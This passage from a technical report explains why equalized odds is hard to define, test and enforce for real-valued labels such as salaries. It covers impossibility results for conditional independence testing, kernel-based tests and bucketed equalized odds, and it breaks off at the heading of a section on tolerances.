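# Equalized odds for real-valued labels: conditioning on label buckets and quantiles

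## Equalized odds and what changes when the label is a real number

Equalized odds is a fairness condition for models that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A model meets it when, among people with the same true outcome, its predictions do not depend on a trait such as race or sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, mainly for yes-or-no outcomes. Many outcomes are numbers, such as a salary, a grade or an insurance premium. The definition applies to these unchanged, but the usual way of checking it does not carry over. Xi and Yu (2025) report in *FairReweighing* that researchers have not agreed on how to formulate fairness for such problems.

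In a model that predicts people's salaries from their occupation, education and experience, the *label*, Y, is a person's true salary, and the *prediction*, Ŷ, is the model's output for that person. The *protected attribute*, A, is the trait that should not matter, here whether the person is a woman or a man. An auditor can check whether the model satisfies equalized odds using only these three values for each person. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion "oblivious" because it does not depend on the model's inputs or inner workings.

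The condition rests on the idea of independence. Prediction and protected attribute are *independent*, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A, when knowing the group does not change the probability of any prediction:

P(Ŷ ∈ S | A = a) = P(Ŷ ∈ S), for every group a and every set S of predictions.

The set S might be "all predictions above $60,000". They are *conditionally independent given the label*, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, when the same holds among people who share a label:

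P(Ŷ ∈ S | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ∈ S | Y = y), for every a, every S and every label value y.

Suppose someone knows that a person earns $60,000 and then learns that she is a woman. Under conditional independence, learning her sex gives them no reason to revise their guess about what the model predicted for her. Likewise, someone who knows only a person's salary can't guess the person's sex any better by also learning the prediction.

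*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute, Ŷ ⊥ A. Equalized odds, which some papers call separation, requires the same independence conditional on the label, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

### Two classes

Suppose the model only sorts people into high earners (above $60,000) and low earners. Statistical parity then means that the model marks the same share of women and of men as high. *Classical equalized odds* requires two rates to match across the groups. The *true positive rate* is the share of actual high earners whom the model marks as high, and the *false positive rate* is the share of actual low earners whom it marks as high. The same idea extends to any finite set of classes.

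The following invented figures are for two models applied to the same 200 people. Forty of the 100 women and 60 of the 100 men are high earners.

| Model | Group | High earners marked high | Low earners marked high | All people marked high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Women | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 44 of 100 |
| Model 1 | Men | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56 of 100 |
| Model 2 | Women | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 60 of 100 |
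| Model 2 | Men | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 60 of 100 |

Model 1 satisfies equalized odds because both rates are the same for men and women, but it fails statistical parity (44% against 56%). Model 2 has perfect parity but performs poorly for women. It classifies every man correctly, but in effect uses a biased coin toss to decide which women to mark as high.

Model 2 illustrates the first of two complaints about parity that Hardt and colleagues took from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) make the same complaint in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, where they note that parity permits accurate predictions for one group and random ones for another, so long as the overall proportions match. This can happen without ill intent, for instance when there is little training data on the smaller group. Equalized odds prevents it,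 because a model that is perfect for men must also be perfect for women.

The other complaint is that parity rules out perfect predictions. A model that classified all 200 people correctly would mark 40% of women and 60% of men as high, so it would fail parity. It would satisfy equalized odds, because when Ŷ = Y, the prediction doesn't depend on the protected attribute once Y is fixed.

Neither argument shows that a model is good just because it satisfies equalized odds, since a model that marks everybody as high also satisfies it. Conditioning on the label also means accepting the label as given. If an employer underpays women, a model that exactly reproduces the underpaid salaries satisfies equalized odds. Tang and Zhang (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Attainability and Optimality*, where they treat the recorded data as unbiased and ask only whether the prediction adds bias.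 Xi and Yu leave it to domain experts to judge whether the labels are fair.

### A real-valued label

The same formula applies when the label is the salary itself. Hardt and colleagues say their definition covers labels in any space, including continuous ones. But a continuous variable takes any particular value with probability zero, so P(Ŷ ∈ S | Y = y) can no longer be a ratio of two probabilities. Using conditional densities solves this problem, and the equation then has to hold for almost every y instead of every y. In this report, *exact equalized odds* means Ŷ ⊥ A given the exact value of Y.

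*Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) plots predictions against labels, with one panel for each group. If the label is salary, a vertical slice at $60,000 contains the predictions for everyone who earns $60,000. Exact equalized odds holds when every slice has the same distribution in both panels. In the paper's simulated example, nine people in ten belong to one group, and an ordinary linear regression fits that group well (a root mean squared error of 1.79) and the other badly (4.96). The slices plainly differ between the panels, but we can see this only by blending neighbouring points together, since a vertical line through a plot of real salaries will usually hit one point or none.

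That is the whole difficulty. In the two-class table, the true positive rate for women under Model 1 was 32 divided by 40. Try the same at a salary of $61,350. Perhaps one woman in the data earns exactly that, so the "rate" for women is a single prediction. No man does, so the rate for men is zero divided by zero. Collecting more people doesn't help if the label is truly continuous, since exact ties then have probability zero at any sample size. (Real salaries come in whole cents, so ties do turn up eventually, just not in useful numbers.)

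Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) wrote in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* that equalized odds can be defined for regression, but that it is very difficult to tell from data whether a model satisfies it, "as each true label may be seen only once." Later papers repeatedly return to this point.

One of their own data sets, Communities and Crime, shows how severe this problem can be. It covers 1,994 communities in the United States, and the task is to predict each one's rate of violent crime. Race is the protected attribute, and 227 communities fall in the smaller group. If every crime rate were unique, each slice would contain only one community, so the two groups could not be compared within any slice.

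The labels in this file do repeat. According to the documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), the compilers scaled every numeric column to the range 0.00 to 1.00 by sorting values into equal intervals. The copy on the data-sharing site OpenML, Redmond's *us_crime* (2014), has 98 distinct values of the crime rate, which is about 20 communities per value, and between two and three from the group of 227. So the remark by Berk and colleagues is not literally true of the file, but only because the compilers had already sorted the labels into roughly a hundred buckets. These are narrow except for the top one, which takes in every value more than three standard deviations above the mean. In the unrounded release, Redmond's *communities-and-crime*, which covers 2,215 communities, many columns have more than 2,000 distinct values.

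Two or three communities per label value are still far too few to estimate a distribution, because with two communities any rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

(The figure of 227 needs a caveat of its own. Berk and colleagues say they formed the groups by checking whether a column named blackPerCap, which they describe as the percentage of Black residents, exceeds the matching columns for other races. The UCI documentation lists blackPerCap as per capita *income* among Black residents, and gives the comparison of blackPerCap with whitePerCap as its example of one that is not meaningful. If the code did what the text describes, the 227 are not the communities where Black residents are the largest group. The arithmetic about sparse labels is the same either way.)

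The prediction is now a real number as well, which adds a second difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues note that when predictions are 0 or 1, equal averages are enough for independence, because the average of a yes-or-no variable determines its whole distribution. Equal averages are not enough when the predictions are salaries. Suppose that, among people who earn $60,000, the model predicts $58,000 for every woman, but $48,000 for half the men and $68,000 for the other half. The averages are equal, but the predictions badly violate exact equalized odds. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, explain that regression is computationally harder because its fairness measures require conditional densities, such as the density that a system will overcharge someone by a given amount, whereas classification measures compare rates.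 *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes a relaxation that compares only the conditional mean, and possibly the conditional variance.

The same work argues that the perfect-predictor argument is an artifact of discrete classification and has less force in regression. This objection has some merit. Berk and colleagues point out that perfect regressors almost never exist in practice, and a nearly perfect regressor can still be far from satisfying equalized odds. Imagine a salary model that is exactly $1 too low for every woman and exactly $1 too high for every man. The model is very accurate, yet anyone who knows the true salary can infer the person's sex from the prediction, so exact equalized odds fails completely. This cannot happen with two classes. If a two-class model errs on at most 1% of the people in each group and class, its error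 rates differ across groups by at most one percentage point. The argument that accurate models must serve every group still holds for real-valued labels, but the claim that accuracy brings a model closer to equalized odds requires a measure of closeness, which the exact condition does not provide.

### Defining, measuring and enforcing

When people say that equalized odds is hard for real-valued labels, they may have any of three tasks in mind.

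Equalized odds is easy to define for real-valued labels, and Hardt and colleagues did so in 2016. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) nevertheless reports that there is no known criterion for regression resembling equalized odds, and supplies one "for completeness". This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2016 definition and makes more sense as a sign that no workable version has become standard.

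Measuring or testing equalized odds means using a sample of people to check whether, or how badly, a finished model violates it. Hardt and colleagues assumed the joint distribution was known, because with two classes, two groups and two possible predictions it consists of only eight probabilities, which a decent sample can estimate well. With a real-valued label, the distribution is no longer a short list of probabilities. Romano and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had a rigorous way to check a learned model for equalized odds, and they proposed a test. A general theorem limits what any such test can achieve without further assumptions. The theory in Xu's *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) covers continuous, discrete and mixed variables, but the practical estimator handles only discrete ones, since continuous variables often require an auxiliary model of the densities.

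*Enforcing* the condition means training a model, or adjusting its output, so that the condition holds. Romano and colleagues called this "a relatively open problem" for labels that are real-valued or have many classes. Scarce data is part of the reason, but Tang and Zhang find that even with unlimited data, a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input, can satisfy equalized odds only under rather restrictive conditions. In one linear setting with non-Gaussian noise, no linear model that uses the non-protected feature can satisfy it. If the model may add randomness to its output, a non-trivial solution exists under mild assumptions, but two people with identical records can then receive different predicted salaries.

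A model can violate equalized odds and still pass a test for it because the sample is too small to reveal the violation. A training procedure can also reduce its penalty without achieving equalized odds.

Researchers have responded to the shortage of repeated labels in three ways. The first is to sort the labels into buckets, such as $50,000 to $60,000, and require predictions to be independent of the protected attribute within each bucket. The second is to keep the label continuous and estimate how strongly predictions depend on the protected attribute, using information from people with nearby labels. Berk and colleagues penalize pairs of people from different groups, weighting each pair by how close their labels are, while Steinberg and colleagues use classifiers that predict the protected attribute. The third is to stop conditioning on the label and compare the groups' predictions or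 average errors. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026), for example, imposes parity only at a few chosen quantiles or thresholds. These are quantiles of the *prediction*, so the constraint might equalize the median predicted salary of women and men, regardless of what either group actually earns.

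## Why exact equalized odds cannot be tested without assumptions

The *null hypothesis* in a test of equalized odds is that the condition holds. An auditor records the label, prediction and protected attribute of each of n sampled people, then applies a fixed rule that either rejects the null or doesn't. The null includes a huge collection of distributions, because populations can differ in the spread of salaries, the share of women at each salary and the size of the model's errors, and still satisfy Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Even if the condition holds, the auditor doesn't know which of these distributions the data came from.

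A test has *level* α if it rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in the null, so α caps the rate of false alarms. Its *power* against a distribution that violates the condition is the probability that it rejects under that distribution. An auditor who ignored the data and rejected at random with probability 0.05 would have a test with level 0.05 and power 0.05 against every violation, so a test is useful only against violations where its power exceeds its level.

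### When labels repeat

Suppose six people in the sample earn exactly $60,000. The model predicts $52,000, $54,000 and $55,000 for the three women, and $57,000, $58,000 and $61,000 for the three men. If predictions don't depend on sex once salary is fixed, any three of the six were equally likely to be the women. There are 20 ways to pick three people from six, and only one gives the women the three lowest predictions. This outcome therefore has a 1 in 20 chance, and a test at level 0.05 rejects.

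With many salary values, the auditor shuffles the sexes within each value and never across values. For each shuffle, the auditor computes some measure of the gap between women's and men's predictions, and rejects equalized odds if at most a share α of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that this *local permutation test* has level α for every distribution and every choice of measure. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) gives an even stronger result for discrete labels by constructing a test that keeps its level at every sample size and makes only finitely many mistakes as the data accumulate, whether or not the condition holds.

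The proof for the permutation test does not require discrete labels, so the test remains valid for real-valued salaries. But if every salary is unique, the only permitted shuffle leaves everyone in place. The gap after shuffling then equals the real gap, so the test never rejects, even when equalized odds is violated.

### The theorem

One might hope that a cleverer test would do better, perhaps by borrowing information from people with similar salaries. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that none can, unless the auditor assumes something about the population. Call a distribution of (Ŷ, A, Y) continuous if it has a joint density. In the notation of equalized odds, their theorem is:

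> For any sample size n and any α between 0 and 1, if a test rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution where Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, then it also rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution where this condition fails.

No valid test can therefore detect violations of exact equalized odds more often than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random with the same false alarm rate. If a test detects some violation 90% of the time, it also raises false alarms about 90% of the time on some distributions that satisfy exact equalized odds.

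A protected attribute such as sex has no density, but Shah and Peters remark that their proof also works when the prediction and the attribute are discrete, as long as the label is continuous. Knowing that all the values lie in a bounded range doesn't help, and neither does collecting more data, since the theorem holds at every sample size n. A corollary extends it to tests that reach their level only in the limit, provided they do so uniformly over the null.

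Here the power is trivial against every violation, including a model that predicts $1 for every woman and $1 million for every man, whereas tests that assume little typically have low power only against subtle violations. Shuffling the sex labels across the whole sample gives a valid test of statistical parity, Ŷ ⊥ A, with no assumptions, and it would detect this model's disparity with a few dozen people. But it can't establish that the model violates exact equalized odds, because the model would satisfy that condition if the exact salary determined a person's sex.

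### Hiding the group in the digits

The proof relies on that possibility. Suppose the model predicts $5,000 less for women than for men with the same salary in some population, and a test rejects 90% of the time on samples of 1,000 people from that population. We then change the population as follows.

1. Write out each salary as an infinite decimal and cut it off after the tenth decimal place.
2. In the eleventh place, write 0 for a woman and 1 for a man.
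3. Fill all later places with random digits, so that the salary is still a continuous variable.

Each salary has changed by at most a ten-billionth of a dollar and the predictions haven't changed, but the exact salary now determines sex. People with exactly the same salary all have the same sex, so Ŷ ⊥ A | Y holds trivially. A test with level 0.05 must therefore reject at most 5% of the time on the changed population. But we can pair each sample from the old population with one from the new that agrees with it to ten decimal places. If the test's result doesn't depend on the eleventh decimal place, it still rejects about 90% of the time on the new population, so it doesn't have level 0.05.

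Of course, somebody could design a test that does check the eleventh digit. Shah and Peters deal with this by having many codes available. They first approximate the set of samples on which the test rejects by a finite collection of boxes, meaning ranges of values, for which tiny shifts hardly matter. The approximation leaves some error, and a perverse test might concentrate its peculiarities exactly where a given code puts the data. So they consider a large number of codes that produce nearly non-overlapping distributions. The leftover error can't be large for all of these at once, and at least one code therefore goes undetected. (Their version works in binary and hides a rounded copy of a continuous variable. A two-valued attribute needs only one digit.)

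Some violations are not close, in total variation distance, to any distribution that satisfies the condition. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Shah and Peters give an example of a violation that is at least 1/24 away from every bounded continuous distribution in the null. In the salary example, the original and changed populations are much farther apart. The event "the eleventh digit is 0 for a woman or 1 for a man" has probability 1 in the changed population and about 1/10 in the original. An auditor could tell the two apart with a sample of a handful of people, but only if the auditor knew which code to look for.

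Small differences in the label can mislead a test of equalized odds even when they don't fully determine the group. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example in which the thirtieth decimal digit of the conditioning variable affects both of the other variables, each with its own independent noise. These two variables are conditionally independent, but they look strongly dependent to anyone who doesn't check that digit. Pay scales could create a similar problem with larger, more realistic differences. Suppose a hospital pays many of its nurses, most of them women, exactly $61,350, while a building firm pays its site managers, most of them men, $61,400. The exact salary then reveals a lot about occupation, and so about both sex and the model's prediction. An auditor who treats the two salaries as interchangeable could find a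 dependence between sex and prediction that disappears at each exact salary.

### A population in which no salary repeats

Angelopoulos and colleagues present a shorter proof, without digits, of a closely related theorem, which they credit to Kim and colleagues (2022). The proof again starts from a population that violates the condition and has a continuous label, and draws a very long list of M people from it. It then treats the list as a population. No two people on the list have the same salary, so a person's salary determines both their sex and the model's prediction. Exact equalized odds therefore holds trivially on the list, and a valid test must reject with probability at most α when the auditor samples n people from it with replacement.

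How different is such a sample from n fresh draws from the original population? The only difference is that the same person can turn up twice. The second draw repeats an earlier one with probability at most 1/M, the third with probability at most 2/M, and so on, which gives

P(some repeat) ≤ 1/M + 2/M + … + (n − 1)/M = n(n − 1)/2M.

The test's power against the original violation is therefore at most α + n(n − 1)/2M. For 1,000 people and a list of a billion, the extra term is about 0.0005. The list exists only in the proof, so we can make M as large as we like, which means the power is at most α.

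A sample can't rule out a hidden code, because any n people with n distinct salaries fit some lookup table from salary to sex and prediction. This argument also covers a two-valued attribute directly. It requires more of the test than Shah and Peters do, because the test must also be valid for a list, which is a discrete population. An auditor might reply that the test only needs to be valid for continuous salaries, but the digit construction extends the argument to that case.

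Real salaries come in whole cents, so strictly speaking the label is discrete. An exercise in the same textbook covers this case: if a test is valid for every distribution in the null, its power is at most α plus the probability that any two people in the sample share a label value. Suppose, to make the arithmetic easy, that salaries spread evenly over a range of $100,000, which contains 10 million possible values. A sample of 500 people contains 124,750 pairs, so the chance of any tie is at most about 1.2%, and no test at level 0.05 has power above 0.063. With 10,000 people we would expect about five ties and the bound no longer restricts anything, but the local permutation test still has very little to work with. Only ties between a woman and a man are of any use. Three of those allow eight shuffles, so even the most lopsided result has a 1 in 8 chance. (Actual salaries bunch at round numbers,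 which helps.)

The rounded crime rates in the Communities and Crime data repeat too seldom to estimate a distribution at each value. A test doesn't need those estimates, because it can combine small amounts of evidence across all 98 values. An auditor can therefore test exact equalized odds for the rounded rate, but not for the rate before rounding.

### Asking for less

Both proofs assume that a test controls its false alarm rate uniformly, meaning for all distributions in the null at once. Many everyday tests have only *pointwise asymptotic level*, meaning that for each fixed distribution in the null, the false alarm rate ends up at or below α as the sample grows, but how large the sample must be depends on the distribution. The textbook t-test for whether a mean is zero has only this weaker property if we assume nothing beyond a finite variance. With enough data it also detects any nonzero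 mean, which no test with uniform control can do, by a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage. Equalized odds might also become testable if we required only pointwise asymptotic level.

Two published arguments implied that it would. Sutherland reports that both proofs were wrong and settles the question with a two-part result.

No test with pointwise asymptotic level α reliably detects every violation of equalized odds. For any such test and any ε > 0, there is a violation against which the test's power, in the limit of infinite data, is at most α + ε. This holds even when the violating distributions have smooth densities.

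The proof uses a population in which the salary range is divided into very thin stripes of two alternating kinds. In one kind, three quarters of the people are men and three quarters of the predictions are high. In the other, both shares are one quarter. Exact equalized odds holds because salary determines the stripe, and within each stripe the prediction is independent of sex. But when neighbouring stripes are pooled, 5/8 of the men and 3/8 of the women get high predictions. A population without stripes, where 5/8 of men and 3/8 of women get high predictions at every salary, violates equalized odds. For any given test and sample size, thin enough stripes make the test's rejection rates on the two populations as close as we like.

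That argument covers only one sample size at a time. To cover a whole sequence, Sutherland builds a single population from segments of the salary range, each with a much smaller share of the people than the one before. The stripes in each successive segment are thin enough to cause false alarms at a larger sample size. The condition holds throughout the population, yet the false alarm rate keeps returning, at larger and larger sample sizes, to roughly the test's lowest limiting power against any violation. If that lowest power were clearly above α, the test wouldn't have pointwise level α.

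Sutherland states this for three continuous variables, so the statement doesn't cover a two-valued attribute. The stripe construction depends only on whether each variable is in the lower or upper half of its range, so it would probably work for one too.

The positive part does cover any kind of attribute. There is a measure of dependence, Δ, between 0 and 1, which is zero exactly when the condition holds, and an estimate of it that converges to the true value for every distribution. (The estimate works by cutting the label into cells that narrow as the sample grows.) The auditor picks a threshold δ and rejects with a probability that rises with the estimate, so that in the limit

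P(reject) = α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ).

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the test has limiting power 0.24 against a violation of size 0.02 and limiting power 1 against any violation of size 0.1 or more. It therefore has more limiting power against every violation than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. No test with uniform control can do better than random rejection against even one violation. If the auditor lets δ shrink to zero as data accumulate, to get limiting power 1 against every violation, the test loses pointwise control. With continuous variables, there is then a distribution in the null for which the rejection rate repeatedly comes close to 1 as the sample grows.

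The estimate converges, but at no guaranteed rate, so 10,000 people might be plenty or far too few, and an auditor can't tell which from the sample alone. The t-test has the same weakness in principle, but people use it without much worry because the distributions that break it are rarely a concern in their data. Whether auditors can reasonably treat conditional independence tests the same way depends on how the tests used in practice behave on ordinary data.

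### Kernel tests in practice

He and colleagues examined this for a popular family of tests, and name checking equalized odds among their uses. Translated to the salary model, the tests begin with two regressions, one that predicts Ŷ from the true salary and one that predicts sex (coded 0 or 1) from the true salary. For each person i, multiply what the regressions fail to explain:

Rᵢ = (Ŷᵢ − estimated average of Ŷ at salary Yᵢ) × (Aᵢ − estimated average of A at salary Yᵢ).

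If exact equalized odds holds and the regressions are perfect, Rᵢ averages zero at every salary. Shah and Peters proposed the simplest test based on this fact, the *generalised covariance measure*, as a partial answer to their own theorem. It divides the average of the Rᵢ by its standard error and rejects when the result is far from zero. They prove that the false alarm rate stays near the nominal rate if both regressions are reasonably accurate. The main requirement is that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The test still needs an assumption, but the assumption is now about how well a regression works, which statisticians are used to judging.

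The simplicity has a cost. If a model favours men at low salaries and women at high ones, the Rᵢ can cancel. The test also misses a model whose predictions for women and men differ in spread but not in average. The *kernel-based conditional independence test* addresses the cancellation by comparing people in pairs. In its simplest form it averages

k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) · Rᵢ · Rⱼ

over all pairs, where the *kernel* k is a similarity score that is large when two salaries are close. Dependence at $40,000 then can't cancel opposite dependence at $140,000. Further kernels, applied to the predictions themselves, let the test detect differences in spread as well as in averages.

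In one simulation, He and colleagues drew a conditioning variable from a normal distribution and built two other variables from it, one using a cosine and the other an exponential, with a little noise added to each. The noise terms were either independent, so the null hypothesis held, or had a correlation that changed sign as the conditioning variable changed. The covariance measure raised few false alarms here but failed to detect the sign-changing dependence. The kernel test could detect it, but this depended heavily on the kernel's width, which sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. A kernel that is too wide mixes positive and negative dependence, while one that is too narrow leaves almost no pairs to compare.

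The test's false alarm rate depended on how well the regressions were trained. With 1,000 training points, the rate stayed under control at the nominal level of 0.05 for every kernel width. With 200, it rose sharply at some widths. He and colleagues also tried choosing the width that maximizes estimated power, which worked well when there was real dependence. When there was none and the regressions were poor, this procedure tended to pick a width at which the regression errors looked most like dependence.

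A harder simulation had a three-dimensional conditioning variable, with 200 points for training and 200 for testing:

| Which coordinates matter | False alarms (nominal rate 0.05) | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| The same one for both regressions and the dependence | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| A different one for each | 0.10 | 0.08 |

These are averages over only 100 runs, so the false alarm rates have standard errors of three or four percentage points. Still, 0.21 is about four times the test's nominal rate. The rate is this high because two regressions on the same coordinate tend to go wrong in the same places. In a salary audit, suppose the regression for Ŷ and the regression for sex are both too low above $150,000. Both sets of residuals are then positive on average for high earners, which counts in the test as evidence that the model favours men.

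More test data makes this worse. If the regressions stay fixed while the number of test points n grows, the statistic converges to a positive constant while the rejection threshold shrinks like 1/n. With enough test points, the test is almost certain to reject a model that satisfies the condition. An auditor with a large sample therefore has to use part of it to improve the regressions.

He and colleagues saw the same sensitivity on photographs. They reran an earlier study that tested whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, carries information about age beyond the rest of the picture. With a pretrained network as the age regression, the p-values (the smallest level at which a test rejects) had stayed above 0.05. When they trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region, although the photographs were the same.

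They attribute the difficulty to the regressions alone. If the auditor knew the true conditional averages, a simple version of the kernel test would have a guaranteed level at every sample size and would detect any violation given enough data. This fits the theorem, because a regression on a finite sample will miss a hidden code. Equalized odds is probably somewhat easier to test in practice than the table suggests, since a salary or a grade has one dimension rather than three, and 1,000 training points were enough in the one-dimensional simulation. But that simulation used smooth curves with mild noise, and an auditor has no general way to confirm that real data are as smooth or as mildly noisy.

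### What an auditor can still do

The theorem rules out a specific kind of report, one that finds a violation of exact equalized odds at the 5% level and adds that the finding holds whatever the population looks like. It also undermines the opposite report. If a test was valid without assumptions, its failure to reject tells us nothing, because it would have failed to reject at least 95% of the time in any case. (Certifying that the condition holds *exactly* is hopeless even with two classes, since a violation that affects one person in a billion leaves almost every sample unchanged.)

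An auditor can choose among several assumptions. A *smoothness assumption* bounds how fast the distribution of predictions may change as the label changes. This excludes the codes and stripes, which all need that distribution to jump back and forth between salaries a tiny distance apart, and makes permutation tests within narrow buckets approximately valid. The bound must be a specific number, because Sutherland's negative result still holds when every distribution in the null changes continuously with the label but no common limit applies to how fast. The sample alone can't provide this number, because no sample can exclude sufficiently thin stripes, so the auditor has to justify it from knowledge of how pay works. Alternatively, the auditor can assume that predictions tend to rise with the label, or that the distribution of the protected attribute at each label value is known, as tests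 that resample the attribute do.

An auditor can also still report an estimated amount of dependence without guaranteeing an error rate, because the theorem concerns only decisions that come with such a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from building a model that satisfies the condition. For example, a model that predicts $60,000 for everybody satisfies it by construction, so nobody needs a sample to confirm it.

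The remaining option is to test a different condition, replacing the exact salary with the bucket that contains it. The impossibility depends on conditioning on a variable whose values don't repeat, but there are only a handful of buckets, each shared by many people. The local permutation test then has a guaranteed level without smoothness assumptions, and useful power if the buckets hold enough women and men. However, it tests independence given the bucket, which a model can satisfy while violating exact equalized odds, or violate while satisfying exact equalized odds.

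## Conditioning on label buckets: the definition and its special cases

For most purposes, salaries of $61,350 and $61,400 are the same, so the $50 difference doesn't justify a model predicting $5,000 less for the person with the lower salary. Exact equalized odds permits this because it compares only people with identical salaries. It even permits a $5,000 gap between the predictions for women and men if the eleventh decimal place of their salaries encodes their sex, although that digit couldn't justify the gap. Comparing women and men within the same $10,000 salary range would normally expose the gap.

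In *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Donini and Pontil define fairness using label intervals that the user chooses to suit the application. Their method treats labels in the same interval as indistinguishable. For example, they think it makes no sense to call a group of university students mistreated because average grades differ by less than 5% of the mark range.

Labels can also be less precise than they look. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, use Facebook posts that two annotators each scored from 1 to 9 for emotional tone. The label is the average of the two scores, so two posts may differ by half a point only because one annotator scored one of them a point higher.

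In practice, bucketing gives an auditor more data for each comparison. Ten equal-sized buckets of the Communities and Crime data would hold about 200 communities each, including on average 23 from the smaller group, instead of the two or three from that group at each rounded crime rate. With 23, an auditor can at least estimate a rate, and there are enough communities to shuffle in the local permutation test.

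Buckets are a crude way to express "about the same salary", though. With boundaries at $50,000 and $60,000, a salary of $59,999 is grouped with $50,000 but not with $60,000, and moving the boundaries creates the same problem elsewhere. The moral argument supports comparing people with similar labels, and buckets are one way to do that, chosen largely because they make the arithmetic easy.

### The definition

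A *partition* of the label space divides all possible label values into K non-overlapping sets, B₁ to B_K, called buckets. The *bucket function* q gives the number of the bucket that contains a label, so q(y) = k when y is in B_k. With buckets "below $50,000", "$50,000 to $99,999" and "$100,000 or more", q($61,350) = 2.

*Bucketed equalized odds* is the condition Ŷ ⊥ A | q(Y), or written out:

P(Ŷ ∈ S | A = a, q(Y) = k) = P(Ŷ ∈ S | q(Y) = k), for every group a, bucket k and set S of predictions.

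Among people who earn between $50,000 and $99,999, for instance, women and men must have the same distribution of predicted salaries. If every bucket contains people from every group, both sides of the equality are ordinary ratios, so the definition doesn't need conditional densities.

This definition buckets only the label and leaves the prediction as a real number. Other fairness methods put the prediction on a grid instead. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) does this to enforce statistical parity, which doesn't involve the label.

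The general idea behind the bucketed condition comes from Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*. They start from the observation that any claim of discrimination compares two groups that differ in a protected attribute but share something else, such as their position in a company. *Conditional parity* requires the outcome to be independent of the protected attribute given that shared variable, z. Whoever chooses z is deciding which differences between people may justify different treatment. With z = Y, conditional parity is exact equalized odds, and with z = q(Y) it is the bucketed version. A model may then treat people in different buckets differently, but a difference in salary within one bucket no longer counts as a justification. (This has a cost, since even a perfect prediction can fail if women and men are distributed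 differently within a bucket.)

The condition also fits the framework of Agarwal and colleagues, who write fairness constraints as comparisons of averages given an event. The event can depend on the inputs, the protected attribute and the label, but not on the classifier. For example, the event can be that a person's actual salary is in bucket 2, but not that their predicted salary is.

### The two special cases

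With one bucket (K = 1), q(Y) takes the same value for everyone, so conditioning on it changes nothing and the condition becomes statistical parity, Ŷ ⊥ A.

**One bucket per class.** If Y has finitely many values and each has its own bucket, then conditioning on q(Y) is the same as conditioning on Y, so the condition becomes classical equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

With real-valued predictions, the first case is more demanding than equal averages. The documentation of the software library Fairlearn, in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, writes it as

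P(Ŷ ≥ z | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≥ z), for every group a and every threshold z.

Oneto and Chiappa (2020) call this strong demographic parity in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. It guarantees that the groups will have equal selection rates at any cut-off later used to turn the predictions into yes-or-no decisions.

Between the two extremes, bucketed equalized odds is just classical equalized odds with q(Y) as the label. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that the two-class condition is a special case of the multi-class one, with no theoretical difference between them. A method that handles K classes can therefore take K buckets as its classes, provided that it also accepts real-valued predictions. (Oneto and colleagues list similar special cases for their own measure, which compares average losses within each bucket.)

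### Who has used it

The closest published form for a real-valued label concerns prediction *intervals*. A model might predict that someone earns between $48,000 and $66,000, and the interval *covers* the person if it contains their true salary. In *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) aim to make coverage independent of the protected attribute given the label. They divide the labels into bins with equal numbers of people and enforce this independence within each bin. Requiring the predicted salary, instead of coverage, to be independent of the attribute within each bin gives bucketed equalized odds.

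Han and colleagues also sort real-valued labels into equal-sized buckets, typically ten or four. They use the buckets to adapt classification methods when training models, but evaluate the models by how much the correlation between prediction and label differs across groups. Their reported fairness scores therefore don't measure bucketed equalized odds.

Work on *fair representations* contains most of what a bucketed version would need. A representation is a list of numbers that one model computes from a person's record and other models use to make predictions. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proves, for two classes, that if the representation has the same distribution for both groups within each class, then every classifier that uses only the representation satisfies equalized odds. The proof bounds the total variation distance between the groups' outputs by the distance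 between their representations. The same argument works within buckets, because an event about the prediction is also an event about the representation.

Ritov and colleagues state that, for any z, if a variable satisfies conditional parity, so does anything computed from it. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) uses a softer condition, low *mutual information* between the representation and the protected attribute given the label, meaning that one reveals little about the other once the label is known. It notes that the label need not be binary. Any of these conditions extends easily to buckets of a real-valued label, but the bucketed condition for representations doesn't seem to have a standard source.

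### Allowing a tolerance

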